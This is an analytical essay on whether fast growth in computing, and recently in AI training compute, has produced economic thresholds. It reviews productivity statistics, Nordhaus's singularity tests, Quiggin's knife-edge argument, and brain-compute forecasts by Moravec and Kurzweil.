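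When US productivity accelerated in 1995, many people thought David had been right. Gordon disagreed, arguing that diminishing returns set in so quickly that the greatest benefits of computers already lay a decade or more in the past. David's comparison with electricity is also weak evidence that a steep phase matters. The price of electricity fell by about 2 percent a year after inflation, much more slowly than the price of computing (Jovanovic and Rousseau 2002, *Moore's Law and Learning-By-Doing*). If David's account is correct, the gains in factories did not come from a fast fall in price. The comparison also doesn't fix the length of the delay in advance, so it could have fitted an acceleration in 1985 or 2005 just as well.

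A related explanation is that firms spend heavily on reorganising before they see any benefit, and this spending is not counted in the statistics. Suppose a firm with 100 workers produces $10 million of goods a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its operations for a year, and output falls to $9 million. The hours worked are unchanged, so measured productivity falls 10 percent, even though the ten workers have produced something valuable. The next year they return to their old jobs, and the new methods raise output to $10.5 million. Measured productivity rises 17 percent, although the true improvement is 5 percent. If many firms do this at once, the statistics will show a slump followed by an exaggerated boom.

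Some evidence supports this account. Jorgenson and colleagues cite studies of individual firms in which computers benefited firms only when combined with new working practices and training. They also cite research by Susanto Basu and John Fernald that links growth in multifactor productivity to growth in IT capital some years earlier. The timing after 2000 also fits. Investment in IT slowed sharply and productivity accelerated, as one would expect if the disruption from new systems had levelled off while the benefits of earlier ones were arriving.

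But the size of the effect is uncertain. Kiley estimated disruption costs large enough to cancel all the benefits of computers until the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel thought this estimate was exaggerated, because computers need a lot of support long after firms install them. When Byrne and colleagues included such costs in their own model, their estimate of productivity growth changed by less than 0.1 percentage points a year in every period.

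### A forecast of very fast growth

Early in 2002, when optimism about computers was still high, Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau predicted that growth in the coming decades would be much faster than in the twentieth century. They reasoned that producers learn by doing, so the price of a technology falls as its total past output grows:

price = (total past output ÷ B)^−β

Here B is a constant, and β measures how strongly experience lowers the price. They estimated a β of 0.62 for computers, 0.35 for electricity and 0.20 for motor vehicles. Each doubling of total output therefore cut the price by about 35 percent for computers, 22 percent for electricity and 13 percent for vehicles.

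Cheaper computers lead firms to buy more of them, which adds to experience and lowers the price again. In the long run, consumption per person grows at the rate

long-run growth = α × β ÷ (1 − α − β) × growth of the workforce

where α is roughly the share of income that computers earn, adjusted upward because firms also buy other capital to go with them. With α at 0.35, β at 0.62 and a workforce growing 1.05 percent a year, consumption grows 7.6 percent a year and doubles about every nine years.

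This result is extremely sensitive to α, because α and β add up to almost 1. Lowering α from 0.35 to 0.30 cuts long-run growth to 2.4 percent a year, and raising it to 0.38 makes growth infinite. Jovanovic and Rousseau point out this sensitivity. They also found that the learning effect for computers was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for a steady time trend.

Their value for α is probably much too high. They assumed that computers and related equipment earned about 18 percent of all income, because such equipment made up nearly 60 percent of business investment in equipment. Oliner and Sichel's estimates of the income shares of hardware, software and communications equipment for 1996–99 add up to 6.3 percent. Using 6.3 percent in the same formulas, with everything else unchanged, lowers α to 0.16 and the forecast from 7.6 to about 0.5 percent a year.

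The model also assumes that computers' share of the economy stays constant, an issue the economist Arnold Kling raised in a comment on Tuomi's work. In *The Pessimist*, Kling gave the example of a computer sector that makes up 6 percent of the economy and whose productivity grows 20 percent a year, adding 1.2 points to overall growth. The sector's later contribution depends on whether its share rises or falls. In the United States, the share of business output from making computers, communications equipment and chips fell by more than 70 percent between 2000 and 2012, largely because production moved abroad.

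Jovanovic and Rousseau used the history of electricity and cars to estimate when growth would speed up. Their model had predicted too much productivity growth from 1909 to 1940 and too little for the next half-century. For computers, it had predicted too much from 1974 to 1999, so they expected productivity to grow faster than the model predicted for a similarly long period starting around 2000. Productivity grew quickly for about four years, but then its growth halved. The 7.6 percent is a long-run rate that the model approaches very slowly, so a few years of slow growth do not refute it, but they are early evidence against the prediction of much faster growth in the coming decades.

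### Why growth fell back after 2004

More cautious forecasts were also too high. In 2007, when the slowdown had already begun, Jorgenson and colleagues expected productivity to grow about 2.5 percent a year over the next decade. The financial crisis of 2008 doubtless worsened the slowdown, but it came too late to have started it.

These are the estimates of Byrne and colleagues for all three periods, in percentage points a year:

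| | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using IT | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Making IT | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Everything else | 0.79 | 1.56 | 0.92 |
| Total | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |

All three parts of the acceleration largely disappeared. From 1974 to 2012, productivity grew an average of 1.9 percent a year, less than the average of about 2.25 percent since 1889. Computing price-performance improved many thousandfold in those 38 years, but it raised productivity growth above its long-run average for no more than nine of them.

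One possible explanation is that growth continued but statisticians failed to record it. Official price indexes probably understated the improvement in chips after 2004, and statistics on software and other electronic equipment have similar problems. ITIF (2016), a think tank that promotes technology policy, reported an estimate by David Byrne and Carol Corrado that IT contributed 1.4 points a year to productivity growth from 2004 to 2014, more than twice the 0.64 points in the table. But a higher estimate for IT doesn't by itself mean that total growth was higher, because everything else may have contributed less.

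Measurement errors could explain the slowdown only if they were also much larger after 2004 than before. The industries that produce IT never made up as much as 7 percent of US business output. To account for a slowdown of 1.5 percentage points a year, statisticians would have to understate growth in these industries' output by more than 20 percentage points a year beyond any earlier error. They could also be missing some value elsewhere, such as in free online services, but mismeasurement is unlikely to account for most of the slowdown.

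Slower progress in chips is a second possible explanation for the productivity slowdown. Chip makers used to need about three years to shrink the smallest features on a chip by 30 percent, but from 1993 to 2003 they needed only 1.9 years. This acceleration began two years before the one in productivity, which makes a connection plausible. After 2003 they needed 2.3 years, still well under three, while productivity growth fell all the way back to its old rate. The performance of Intel's processors improved about 30 percent a year from 2001 to 2012, which was slower than in the 1990s but still substantial.

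Coyle and Hampton reject this explanation because, in their view, the fall in computing costs slowed only in the mid-2010s, a decade too late to explain the productivity slowdown. But their main estimates show processor costs falling more slowly from 2005, so slower progress may have contributed. It would not explain why the contribution of multifactor productivity outside the IT industries fell from 0.90 points a year to 0.06. Coyle and Hampton argue more convincingly that firms had plenty of computing power but found it hard to use productively.

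Gordon thought businesses had already made the most valuable changes. The Moscow Times (2013) quotes his view that electronic commerce was "largely completed by 2005", after which innovation turned to smaller and more convenient devices for entertainment and communication. The article replied that online sales were still growing at double-digit rates. However, sales can grow without productivity growing. A shop gains a lot when it moves its stock records from paper to a computer, but much less when it later buys a faster computer.

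This view fits the figures best. A one-time reorganisation raises the level of productivity permanently, but raises its growth rate only while firms are making the change. Once most large retailers and wholesalers have adopted the new methods, growth returns to its old rate even if computers keep getting cheaper. This view would also explain why productivity grew fast for a few years after growth in IT investment slowed, since firms were still learning to use the technology they had. But the explanation relies mostly on one episode in one country, and Byrne and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same data. They thought mobile devices and cheap connections might produce a second wave after a delay similar to that for personal computers, which had spread for more than a decade before productivity accelerated.

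## The growth of AI computing since 2010

US productivity growth stayed low for years after the boom of 1995–2004. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 1.5 percent a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019. During those years, training compute, the total number of operations that developers use to train an AI model, began to grow faster than price-performance had in either of Nordhaus's steep phases.

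Epoch AI estimates that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning famous in 2012, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶, a billion times as many. If the price-performance of chips doubled every 2.5 years, it improved only about 35-fold between 2012 and 2025. Most of the remaining 30-million-fold increase came from higher spending.

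### When training compute sped up

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) estimates the training compute of 123 important AI systems and fits log-linear trends to it. Training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months before deep learning, about as fast as Moore's law, and every 4 to 9 months afterwards.

It is unclear exactly when the second period began, because training compute made no visible jump, but the choice of date hardly affects the result. In the later period, compute doubled every 5.6 months if the period starts in 2010 and every 5.7 months if it starts in 2012. In the earlier period, it doubled every 21.3 months if the period ends in 2009 and every 19.6 months if it ends in 2011. With either date, the growth rate rose three- to fourfold. The earlier rate is rough because it comes from about twenty systems spread over nearly sixty years.

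The choice of systems matters much more. Sevilla and colleagues describe one earlier study that used 15 systems and found a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012–18, and another that found growth had almost stopped after 2017. The second relied on a comparison in which training GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, seemed to have taken only 1.5 times as much computation as training AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. Epoch AI's table of training runs now lists a figure for AlphaGo Zero about 300 times lower than that comparison implies. On the new figure, training GPT-3 took almost 500 times as much computation, so the comparison no longer suggests that growth had almost stopped.

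In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many estimates. The growth rate still depended on the sample:

| Sample | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010–24 | 4.1-fold |
| Ten largest models to date | 2010–24 | 5.3-fold |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo versions | after 2018 | 4.2-fold |
| Ten largest, with those versions | after 2018 | 3.3-fold |
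| Notable language models | 2017–24 | 9.5-fold |
| Ten largest language models | after mid-2020 | 5.0-fold |

Language models grew so quickly at first because they started small and were catching up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. Once they caught up, around 2020, their growth slowed to the usual rate.

Epoch AI checked its overall growth rate of four- to fivefold a year by projecting forward from GPT-3 to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The projection was 1–3 × 10²⁵ operations, which includes the estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. But Epoch AI calculated the growth rate using data up to 2024. The rates available in mid-2020 ranged from 3.2-fold a year for all notable models to 6.9-fold for the largest ones, so a forecast made then would have run from about 0.8 to 7 × 10²⁵ operations. That range includes the GPT-4 estimate, but its top is nearly ten times its bottom.

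The fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI now reports for the largest language models has a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold.

### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

Training compute is the money spent on training multiplied by the operations each dollar buys, so the two logarithmic growth rates add up:

growth of training compute = growth of spending + growth of operations per dollar

In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that training costs had been rising 3.5-fold a year. Combined with the 49 percent yearly growth in chip performance per dollar, this implies that training compute grew about 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold figure. In natural logarithms, larger budgets contribute 1.25 and cheaper chips 0.40, so budgets account for about three-quarters of the growth and chips for about one-quarter.

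The split is approximate, partly because the estimates cover different years. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that costs grew more slowly, by 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95 percent interval of 2.0 to 3.1. If the largest models' training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, this rise in spending accounts for about 60 percent of the growth in compute. The remaining 40 percent would include better use of each chip and shorter number formats as well as cheaper hardware. Energy made up 2 to 6 percent of the cost of training, so cheap electricity can't have contributed much.

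In a separate analysis of models since 2018, Epoch AI split the growth in training compute into three causes. The number of chips per training run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of a run by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for 41 percent of the total, longer runs for 33 percent and faster chips for 27 percent. Faster chips tend to cost more, so some of that 27 percent also reflects higher spending.

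Developers can't keep lengthening their training runs. If a run takes too long, a competitor can start later with better chips and algorithms and finish first. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months and expects the largest language models to reach this limit around 2027. Their training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If that stopped, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster.

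The supply of AI chips also limits how fast the largest training runs can grow. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year, its share of all new computing power will double every year, which can't last long. Price-performance, improving at 49 percent a year, accounts for over two-fifths of the growth in computing power sold, a larger share than it contributes to the growth of the largest training runs.

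Individual companies' spending on computing has grown about as fast as training costs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These sums include the cost of running models for customers.

Growth in training compute is hard to use as evidence that computing changes society, because so much of it comes from spending. Companies buy more chips when customers pay for AI or when investors expect that customers will. A steep rise in training compute can be a result of economic change as well as a cause of it. Price-performance has this problem to a smaller degree, since engineers' progress also depends on research budgets.

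### Quiggin's knife-edge

Economists have tried to work out when fast growth in computing would speed up the whole economy. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q (2005), described two possible results of a thousandfold improvement in computing over twenty years. Computers might do mostly what they already did, at almost no cost. Their contribution to economic growth would then shrink toward zero, because people would spend almost nothing on them. Or digital technology might take over one activity after another, as it had with photography and music, and each activity would start to improve as fast as computers.

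Which one happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is constant, then

spending on computation = constant × price^(1 − elasticity)

Suppose the price falls 33 percent a year. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, spending rises 22 percent a year, and a sector that starts at 1 percent of a stagnant economy reaches 10 percent in less than twelve years. If the elasticity is 0.5, spending falls 18 percent a year, and the sector shrinks to 0.1 percent of the economy in the same time. Quiggin called steady growth a knife-edge because the sector's share stays constant only if the elasticity is almost exactly one.

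His example of the second result was communications. Productivity there had grown 4 or 5 percent a year for decades, he wrote, and then jumped to 70 percent a year around 1990 for anything that could be digitized. A few years of such growth across the economy would make most forecasts irrelevant. (The move he cites, from 2,400-baud modems to megabit broadband in 15 years, works out at about 50 percent a year if broadband means one megabit.)

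Quiggin also suggested why the elasticity might stay near one. In weather forecasting, steady improvements in accuracy require exponential growth in computation. If most problems eventually become like this, people will keep buying more computation as it gets cheaper, but the benefits will grow only gradually. In 2005, he thought the elasticity was slightly above one. IT's share of investment had risen significantly, but the part of the economy that IT drove was still small.

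A commenter on the post raised a different obstacle, Amdahl's law. When only part of a job can be sped up, the remaining part soon determines how long the job takes. If computers account for 30 percent of the time a job takes and become infinitely fast, the whole job is finished only 1.4 times as fast. A sector can therefore use many computers and still improve more slowly than they do.

The computing power sold in AI chips has recently grown at a logarithmic rate of 0.92 a year, while its price has fallen at 0.40. The ratio of 2.3 suggests an elasticity well above one, but it is not a true elasticity, because buyers would have bought more chips even at a constant price. AI models had become more useful, and investors expected further progress. Chip rents rose in 2026 while purchases kept growing, which shows that demand had shifted. The share of spending is clearly rising for now, but these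 figures do not show whether it would keep rising if enthusiasm for AI faded.

### Nordhaus's model of an economic singularity

In his 2017 paper on an economic singularity, Nordhaus used data to test a similar question. He separated the effects of consumers' choices from those of firms' production methods.

Americans' spending has shifted slightly away from the fastest-improving goods, which has lowered consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. One group of information goods and services, including telephones, video and internet access, gained a larger share of spending as its prices fell, but Nordhaus found no consistent pattern among the group's six categories. Even if spending shifted toward the fastest-improving goods, the economy's growth could rise only to the rate of its fastest sector.

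On the production side, growth can rise without limit, because firms can use the output of information technology to make more information technology. In Nordhaus's model, all technical progress takes the form of better capital:

growth of output = capital's share × (improvement in capital + growth in its quantity) + labour's share × growth of the workforce

The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace workers with capital when capital becomes cheaper. If the elasticity is below one, the number of workers increasingly limits output. Capital's share of income falls toward zero, and the economy eventually grows no faster than its workforce. At exactly one, capital's share and the growth rate are constant. Above one, capital's share rises toward 100 percent, so each improvement in capital adds more to output. Firms invest part of that output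 in more capital, and growth keeps accelerating.

Suppose the workforce is constant and capital improves by 10 percent a year. If capital earns 30 percent of income and its quantity grows by 5 percent a year, output grows by 0.30 × (10 + 5), or 4.5 percent. If capital earns 80 percent and its quantity grows by 15 percent, output grows by 0.80 × (10 + 15), or 20 percent, and doubles in less than four years. Nordhaus defines the singularity as the time when growth passes 20 percent a year. In his simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25, growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years.

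Capital improves at a constant rate, and growth rises smoothly as capital's share of income increases, without computing having to reach any particular level. Wages rise too, by 200 percent a year in year 80, even though workers' share of income shrinks.

### The six tests

If the economy were approaching a singularity of this kind, several statistics should already be moving in the right direction. Nordhaus checked six, using US data up to about 2015:

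| What the model predicts | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above one | Close to one; possibly higher in recent years | Ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity | Growth peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Rising share of income for capital | Up nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Ratio falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
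| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Rising, mainly through software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Hidden progress showing up outside the IT industries | No broad acceleration | Negative |

The last test addresses the objection that statistics understate the improvement in digital technology. If firms outside the IT industries had much better computers than the statistics show, their output should grow faster than their recorded inputs can explain, and their multifactor productivity would rise.

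For the two positive tests, he extended the trends to see when they would reach the levels at which growth takes off in his simulation. Capital's share of income would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would take more than a century to dominate. These are straight-line projections, but the model predicts acceleration, so the trends would probably reach those levels sooner if the model were right.

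*Failed Singularity Model*, an Overcoming Bias post about an earlier draft, said that the evidence rejected four of the six predictions. That is too strong for the 2017 version, which calls one of those results ambiguous. The elasticity is the most important of the six because it determines the model's outcome. Nordhaus wrote that the data on it "speak softly if at all", and that there was no reason for it to stay constant. If AI makes it much easier to replace workers, estimates from decades when machines could do few of the workers' tasks will not reveal the change in advance.

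The paper's final version appeared in a journal in 2021, before most businesses had used a large language model. Official statistics from 2026 allow a partial update of two tests.

The first is capital's share of income. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, workers received 52.7 percent of output in the nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The rest, which Nordhaus counts as capital's share, was 47.3 percent. At his rate of increase, it would reach 80 percent in about 2096, almost the same date as before. To get there by 2040, it would have to rise by about 2.4 points a year, five times as fast.

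A falling labour share can also have causes unrelated to AI, such as wider profit margins. Nonfinancial corporations' profits per unit of output rose 18.7 percent in the year to the third quarter. Over the same year, hourly pay rose only 0.7 percent after inflation, while productivity rose 2.4 percent. This pattern could fit either the early years of Nordhaus's simulation or an ordinary period of high profits.

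The second is productivity. Output per hour has grown 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. But the average since 1947 is 2.2 percent, so this is a return to normal growth and still a weak result for the singularity. (Nordhaus's own test uses multifactor productivity.)

### The boost from building data centres

AI can raise measured economic growth in two ways. Companies' spending on data centres and chips creates demand, and people who use AI may produce more per hour. The spending would raise growth by the same amount even if the chips did nothing useful, so its effect is not evidence for or against a threshold in computing.

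The AI building boom is very large. US investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and software investment at 9.6 percent, according to the first estimate, reported by Rainey (2026) in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate of overall US economic growth that quarter from an annual rate of 3.4 percent to 4.3 percent, compared with 2.2 percent in the second quarter. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to the AI buildout, software investment and consumer spending.

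Much of this spending adds nothing to US output, because the equipment comes from abroad. If a company imports a chip for $30,000 and installs it in a data centre, investment rises by $30,000, imports rise by $30,000, and GDP does not change. Only work done in the United States, such as putting up the building, adds to GDP. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that in the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted.

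Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the boom's effect on the economy. Data centre construction and equipment had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent in total. The accompanying rise in share prices made people wealthier and more willing to spend. Together, the investment and the extra spending had raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. The economy was already near full employment, so some of the extra demand led to higher interest rates, which hurt other investment. Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter.

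Other estimates are much higher. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports a calculation by Torsten Slok, chief economist of an investment firm. Slok's figure is the contribution of AI-related investment to the growth rate, while Furman's is the effect on the level of GDP after subtracting imports and allowing for interest rates. Furman's is the better guide to what the United States would lose if construction stopped, though he acknowledges that it comes from a single model. In that model, which is almost symmetrical, a collapse in construction and AI share prices would reverse most of the gain.

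### The effect of using AI

The effect of using AI is harder to see. Four Federal Reserve economists reviewed the evidence, most of it available by June 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They found that businesses and consumers were adopting AI rapidly, but that most firms did not use it intensively, if at all. The effects on jobs appeared small and mixed, as did the evidence of an effect on productivity. The clearest changes were in the industries closest to AI. For example, companies that produce AI models already accounted for a noticeable part of the software industry's output.

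The productivity figures look strong. In November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that productivity had risen by that amount over the year to the third quarter. A December revision raised the figure to 2.4 percent. In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the highest since 2020.

But a single quarter is a poor guide. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* reported the same 4.9 percent for the third quarter of 2025. If the 2026 figure is now the highest since 2020, later revisions must have lowered the 2025 one. The 2026 gains were also uneven. Productivity rose 5.0 percent over the year at nonfinancial corporations but fell 0.1 percent in manufacturing.

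Over a longer period, Haver Analytics found that productivity grew by an average of 2.6 percent a year from the end of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, against 1.1 percent in 2013–18. That acceleration of 1.5 percentage points is as large as the one in 1995, but it partly reflects a low starting point, because productivity had fallen during 2022. It also began too early for AI to have caused it, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and hardly any firm can have reorganized its work around such tools within months. Carollo and colleagues likewise conclude that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code).

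Furman sees signs of a small productivity gain from AI "if you squint", but calls them debatable. The growth-contribution formula gives a similar result. If the computing power of AI chips in use has kept pace with sales, it has been growing at a logarithmic rate of roughly 0.9 a year. If those chips earned 0.1 percent of national income, they would add about 0.09 percentage points a year to economic growth, too little to detect. At 0.5 percent of income, they would add about 0.46 points, as much as Oliner and Sichel attributed to the increased use of IT in the late 1990s. For comparison, Anthropic's computing spending at its late-2026 rate, close to $40 billion a year, is a little over 0.1 percent of US GDP.

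AI could thus have a visible effect on productivity within a few years without crossing any threshold, just because it had become a larger part of the economy. But the formula overstates the contribution of chips that don't yet earn their cost, such as those in data centres that companies build ahead of demand.

### The case for a threshold, and the case against

The best evidence that AI is crossing a threshold is what the models can do. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. Before September 2024, the best score on the index rose about 6 points a year. That month OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and the best score has since risen 14 points a year. In 2026, AI systems also solved open problems in mathematics that human experts had failed to solve.

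The mathematical results bear on Nordhaus's distinction between AI and earlier inventions. Steam engines and electricity multiplied what a worker could do, but AI might replace the worker's intelligence. Output per pilot doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, and has no limit when it needs none. In the past, new kinds of work appeared as machines took over old ones, so people still had work. If machines also become better than people at inventing ways to automate work, they could take over tasks faster than new ones appear. A system that finds a proof no person could find is already doing some of the research that such inventions depend on.

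National statistics would not show most of this at first, because few people do mathematical research and proofs are not sold. Even a large increase in the number of solved problems would barely change GDP, so the absence of an economic boom does not rule out a sudden change within mathematics. Productivity gains in ordinary work can also arrive late and take years to appear in official estimates, as they did in the 1990s.

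Neither the growth rate nor the level of AI computing corresponds to a change in the economy. Training compute began growing faster around 2010, but for the next decade productivity grew more slowly than its long-run average. Productivity growth then recovered, while training compute kept growing at roughly the same rate. A delay between growth in computing and its economic effects could explain this, but no one specified the length of that delay beforehand.

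The faster progress in capability is also weak evidence for a threshold in computing. It began with a new training method, while training compute was growing at about its usual rate. The method may work well only on models above a certain size, in which case the change required large amounts of computing. But computing alone was not enough, because models of similar size trained without the method improved more slowly.

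Solving a hard mathematical problem is also very different from running a company or caring for a patient, because a proof is finished once it has been checked, often by computer. Much other work requires information that a model lacks, physical action, or a person who takes responsibility for mistakes. By Amdahl's law, these parts can limit the overall gains even if AI does the rest almost for free. This would explain how AI could progress rapidly in mathematics while its measured effects on employment and productivity remain small.

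The dispute is partly about how easily these bottlenecks can be removed. If they are removed one industry at a time, the result will probably resemble 1995–2004, when productivity grew about 3 percent a year before growth slowed. Nordhaus's singularity requires removing them almost everywhere, so that capital can replace labour across the economy. In that case productivity growth should exceed its historical range and keep rising, and the gains should spread well beyond the companies that make or sell AI. Neither of these changes had appeared in US data by late 2026.

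## Predicted thresholds in computing power: the human brain, chess and Go

Computing might also change society abruptly by reaching an important level, however fast it was growing at the time. Forecasters most often propose the computing power of the human brain as that level. They named it decades in advance, so their predictions can be tested.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how his estimate changed over a quarter of a century:

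| Date of estimate | Operations per second | Method | Machine he expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 10¹² | Counting switching operations in the brain | A project on the scale of Apollo, in about ten years, for a few billion dollars |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | A $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled up by volume | A $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

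Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets out the last calculation. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

retina = 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

brain = 10⁹ × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

The weakest step is the factor of 100,000, which is the brain's volume divided by the retina's. By the article's counts, the brain has only about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and using that ratio instead would give 10¹². Moravec preferred volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

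Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, or 1/30 of Moravec's estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

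Moravec chose $1,000 for economic reasons. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate for the brain, but nobody would use a $20 million machine to do a person's work. He also pointed out that cheaper computing does not always reach the people who need it. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about 100,000 times as powerful, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS, because researchers had less money for each machine and bought cheaper ones.

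### Kurzweil's estimate from synapses

Kurzweil counted connections between neurons instead. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. His projections assumed that specialized neural-network hardware would be at least 100 times cheaper per calculation than an ordinary processor. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he used 10¹⁶ for reproducing what each region of the brain does and 10¹⁹ for simulating the details of every neuron and connection. He kept 2023 for the lower figure.

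The LessWrong post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* explains the brain line on Kurzweil's chart with a slightly different count:

86 billion neurons × 1,000 synapses × 200 signals per second = 1.7 × 10¹⁶

The post gives this as a range of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. A commenter objected that 200 signals a second is far too many and suggested fewer than 10. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* estimates an even lower average of 0.29 signals a second, and probably less than 1.82, though without much confidence. It bases this estimate on the brain's energy use and the firing rates of neurons in the brain's outer layer.

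The table shows when $1,000 would buy each amount of computing power. One column uses Kurzweil's formula. The other starts from the AMD graphics card in the post, which offered 8 × 10¹³ operations per second per $1,000 in 2023, and assumes price-performance doubles every 2.5 years.

| Signals per second | Brain's operations per second | Date by Kurzweil's formula | Date from the AMD card |
|---|---|---|---|
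| 200 | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 2024 | 2043 |
| 10 | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 2020 | 2032 |
| 1.82 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 2017 | 2026 |
| 0.29 | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 2015 | 2019 |

Kurzweil argued that even an error of several orders of magnitude would move his date by only a few years. That is true if computing doubles every year, since a tenfold error then moves the date by 3.3 years. If it doubles every 2.5 years, the same error moves the date by more than eight years.

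### How far later estimates disagree

The most careful later study is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. He compared several ways of estimating the brain's computing power, including counting signals at synapses, comparing parts of the brain with artificial systems that do the same work, and applying a physical limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which under that limit is enough for at most roughly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

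Carlsmith concluded that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, and gave a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. These are estimates of what would be enough, and a computer might do the same tasks with much less, because the most efficient method need not resemble the brain's.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸. If price-performance grows tenfold every five years, that range spans eighty years of progress. The estimates differ partly because they have different goals. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ are for emulating a brain at three levels of biological detail, while Eric Drexler, who compared AI systems with brain regions that do similar tasks, thought that less than 10¹⁵ would match the brain's basic abilities. Estimates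 for the brain's algorithms alone are also disputed. One blog post put them at 10²¹ FLOP/s or more, which it considered out of reach for this century. *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* responds to that post and argues that the question is still open.

### Which lines computers have crossed

Moravec's hardware forecast was good, if a little cautious. By 2023 Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card could do 661 trillion 8-bit operations a second for $1,600, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000. The average AI chip in Epoch AI's series reached 10¹⁴ per $1,000 around the end of 2024, also counting 8-bit operations. Moravec meant the price of a whole computer, not just a chip, but $1,000 was worth about twice as much in 1998, so the two differences roughly cancel. Hardware reached his level between about 2022 and 2025, several years before the 2030 date he predicted.

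At the end of 2025 the average AI chip provided about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second per $1,000, less than a fiftieth of Kurzweil's threshold of 10¹⁶. Even if price-performance keeps growing 49 percent a year, $1,000 will not buy 10¹⁶ until about 2036. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, whereas his formula had implied a gain of more than 200,000-fold. He has since lowered his estimate for the brain to 10¹⁴, which puts the date of reaching it close to the one he first gave.

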